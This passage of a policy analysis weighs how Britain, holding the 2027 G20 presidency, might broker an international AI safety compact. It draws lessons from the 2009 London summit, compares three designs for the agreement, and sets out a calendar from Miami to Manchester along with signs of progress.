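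Burnham's model is the G20's response to the financial crisis. In his September speech to the UN, he recalled that the G20 had formed small working groups, which agreed on principles for each country to carry out, according to ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU para proteger "infraestructuras críticas"* (2026). The leaders set up four of these groups in Washington on 15 November 2008. Gordon Brown, then the British prime minister, hosted the next summit in London 138 days later, on 2 April 2009.

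Leaders at the London summit pledged an extra $1.1 trillion for the world economy, according to the Cabinet Office's *Manchester to host world leaders at the 2027 G20 Summit* (2026). They also created the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial regulators. The board replaced a smaller forum founded in 1999 and brought in all the G20 members. It cannot legally bind its members, so it relies on them to carry out what they have agreed and to let one another review the results.

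Much of this method would work for AI. Small groups can settle technical questions that leaders have no time for, and governments that would refuse a treaty might accept a non-binding body. The network of AI safety institutes is roughly equivalent to the 1999 forum, and Britain could offer to open it to every G20 member. That would bring in China, but only if the existing members were willing to share their testing methods with China.

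The G20 members' reasons for agreeing on AI are much less alike than their reasons for agreeing in April 2009, when several countries had rescued large banks and world trade was collapsing. Each government then wanted the others to spend more, because its own spending would do less good if its trading partners did nothing. The harm from AI is real but less widely shared. Burnham says that Britain had more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined. The United States and China face attacks as well, but they also expect to gain the most from AI.

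Brown also inherited a mandate, because the United States, the G20's most powerful member, had hosted the Washington summit and agreed to the working groups and their deadlines. Burnham will instead inherit a text that points away from new regulation. Brown could also offer money, mainly through a larger International Monetary Fund, to countries that had little influence over banking rules. Burnham is offering the AI Security Institute's expertise, which would help a government that cannot test a model before buying it but is a smaller offer than the computing power and training that many governments want.

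The 2009 crisis did not settle every dispute either. France wanted the leaders to endorse a list of tax havens drawn up by the OECD. China, which is not an OECD member, objected, partly because it feared for Hong Kong and Macau. In the end, the leaders only noted that the OECD had published a list. Banks and governments could still use the list, and China did not have to approve it.

The comparison therefore supports Burnham's choice of working groups but gives him little reason to expect a strong agreement in a year. A serious AI incident could change that. Wilkinson and colleagues at Chatham House advised governments to draft model agreements before a crisis, and a half-finished British draft would be valuable if several G20 members suddenly wanted an agreement. Without an incident, Britain will have to offer its partners other reasons to sign.

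A more modest version of the 2009 approach would also be possible through the Financial Stability Board, which Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, has chaired since July 2025. Bailey called in November for more international cooperation to test new AI models, according to Cyprus Mail's *Burnham to highlight ‘huge risks’ of frontier AI* (2026). The board could ask its members to test how frontier models might damage banks and payment systems. This would need no new institution, but the board could do little about AI in laboratories or hospitals.

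### Three designs for the compact

A text that every G20 member accepts would carry the most political weight. It could probably include a sentence on human control, since both Xi and the American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, have publicly supported it, at least for military decisions. The G20 also has some practice in keeping rivalry out of its AI texts. Turobov (2025) examined 71 official G20 documents from 2016 to 2024 and found that none described AI as a race or competition between states. This may be partly because G20 texts seldom dealt with the AI questions that divide the great powers.

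To get every G20 member to agree, negotiators would probably have to remove most of the substance, including any deadlines and duties. Governments could then cite another voluntary declaration as proof that they had dealt with the problem.

A compact among willing states could go further. Its members could require tests before a model's release, accept one another's test results and set a common deadline for incident reports. The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) reports that the British government wants a regulatory coalition of the willing. Britain and Canada have already laid part of the groundwork. In October they agreed to work on compatible AI security standards, exchange information on new risks and consider joint evaluations, according to a statement in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain* (2026). Britain could also invite countries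 outside the G20, such as Norway and Finland, whose leaders started the September appeal.

Without the United States and China, though, the compact would not cover most frontier development. It would also have to add something to the September appeal and the Paris declaration, because many governments have already signed one or the other. And it might harm Britain's relations with the United States. The G20 adopted its Johannesburg declaration in 2025 although the United States had declined to join it. The Atlantic Council's *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance* welcomed this as a sign that cooperation need not wait for everyone, but Rubio later gave South Africa's disregard for American objections as one reason for excluding the country from the G20.

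The United States would not treat Britain, a close ally, in quite the same way, but Britain has more to lose. *'Rise to this moment'* (Stan, 2026) reports that Burnham announced an AI defence partnership with the United States on the same visit to the UN at which he presented his G20 plan. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he has also described Britain as an "honest broker". Britain would find it difficult to keep that role while leading a group that Washington had refused to join.

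The remaining design is a technical standard that institutes write and companies or regulators adopt separately. The G20 would only have to take note of it, as it did with the OECD's list. No government could veto the standard, and its drafters could revise it whenever models changed. Britain has an advantage in writing such a standard because its institute has about eight times the budget of its American counterpart, which receives about $10 million a year according to the Associated Press.

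A standard of this kind doesn't bind governments. Companies could follow it while compliance was cheap and drop it later, and the missed deadlines after the Seoul summit are a reason to expect that some would. Countries that had no part in the drafting might also refuse to use it. Darren Jones, a former Cabinet Office minister, wanted a multinational treaty on superintelligence instead, because he thought governments had to step in. A treaty would bind governments, but it would also bring back every veto that a separate standard avoids.

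Britain does not have to choose one design now. It could publish the standard first, ask the whole G20 to note it alongside a sentence on human control, and keep the compact among willing states as a fallback. If British officials promote the fallback too early, Washington can treat the G20 talks as a formality, but if they wait until the autumn, the willing governments will have time to agree only on another declaration.

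### The calendar from Miami to Manchester

Britain has about eleven and a half months between the two summits, more than twice as long as Brown had. Most of the important choices fall in the first half of that period. Jonathan Black, a former British sherpa (the official who negotiates for a leader at the G20), told Politico that the sherpas usually shape the outline of a summit agreement at a meeting in December or January and another in March.

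| Date | Meeting | What Britain needs to have settled |
|---|---|---|
| 14–15 December 2026 | G20 summit, Miami | A published outline of the standards, and a private understanding that Washington will discuss AI safety in 2027 |
| December or January, then March 2027 | G20 sherpas | A working group, its mandate, and the kind of document it should produce |
| May 2027 | UN dialogue, New York | An offer of help with testing and skills, and a draft definition of a serious incident to try out on other governments |
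| 21–22 June 2027 | AI summit, Geneva | First users of the standard, and a choice between a text for the whole G20 and one for willing states |
| 27–28 November 2027 | G20 summit, Manchester | A text with only a few disputes left for the leaders |

Little will happen on AI in public at the summit in Miami. Politico expected no separate session on technology, because the war in Ukraine would dominate. Burnham is likely to speak about AI while his officials raise the four principles in private. That is enough for a first meeting if the officials come away with a named American contact. South Africa will not be there, so the officials will have to consult it separately.

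The US-China trade truce expires on 10 January, a date Britain doesn't control, and this will affect that month's talks. If the truce collapsed and the two countries' AI dialogue stopped as a result, the March meeting could be too early for either government to commit to a mandate. Britain could still continue the technical work, which depends more on experts than on political agreement.

At the UN dialogue in May, Britain can find out whether poorer countries see the compact as help or as another set of rules from rich ones. Britain should agree with Switzerland on what each country will announce before it gathers support in Geneva a month later. Otherwise, governments may sign something similar in Geneva and have nothing new to sign in Manchester.

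Burnham has said that November 2027 would be too late to agree on safeguards. The AI Security Institute had estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete alone was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, with newer models, it had lowered that estimate to under five months. If the doubling time stays at five months, models in November 2027 will handle tasks about three times as long as models can when negotiators meet in March, eight months earlier (2^(8/5) ≈ 3).

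A compact that defined a dangerous model by what models could do in March might therefore be out of date when the leaders signed it. The drafters could avoid this by agreeing on a procedure, including who sets the danger threshold and how often they review it. That would also partly address Burnham's worry about delay, because companies and institutes could begin using the procedure in the spring and the leaders could approve it in November.

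### Signs to look for by the end of June 2027

By the time the Geneva summit ends, outsiders should be able to tell whether the preparation is working. Good signs would include:

- The AI Security Institute has published a draft standard, and an institute outside Britain has used it to test a model.
- The sherpas have set up a working group on AI, and the United States and China both send technical officials to it.
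- The main American developers have agreed in writing to let the institute test their models before release. Anthropic's refusal to share its latest model in the summer of 2026 makes its signature the most informative.
- Britain has published a draft law that would impose on its own developers what it wants other countries to require.

The preparation would be in trouble if the standard were still only an outline in June, or if the sherpas' plans treated AI only as a source of growth. It would also be a bad sign if British officials began talking about a chair's statement, like the American one in October, instead of the compact they used to promise.

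Outsiders would learn very little from speeches in favour of human control, because almost every government already supports it in general terms. American silence would also be hard to interpret, since it could mean that the US government is content to let the work proceed or that nobody senior has looked at it. British officials could find out by asking, before the March meeting, which American will attend the working group.
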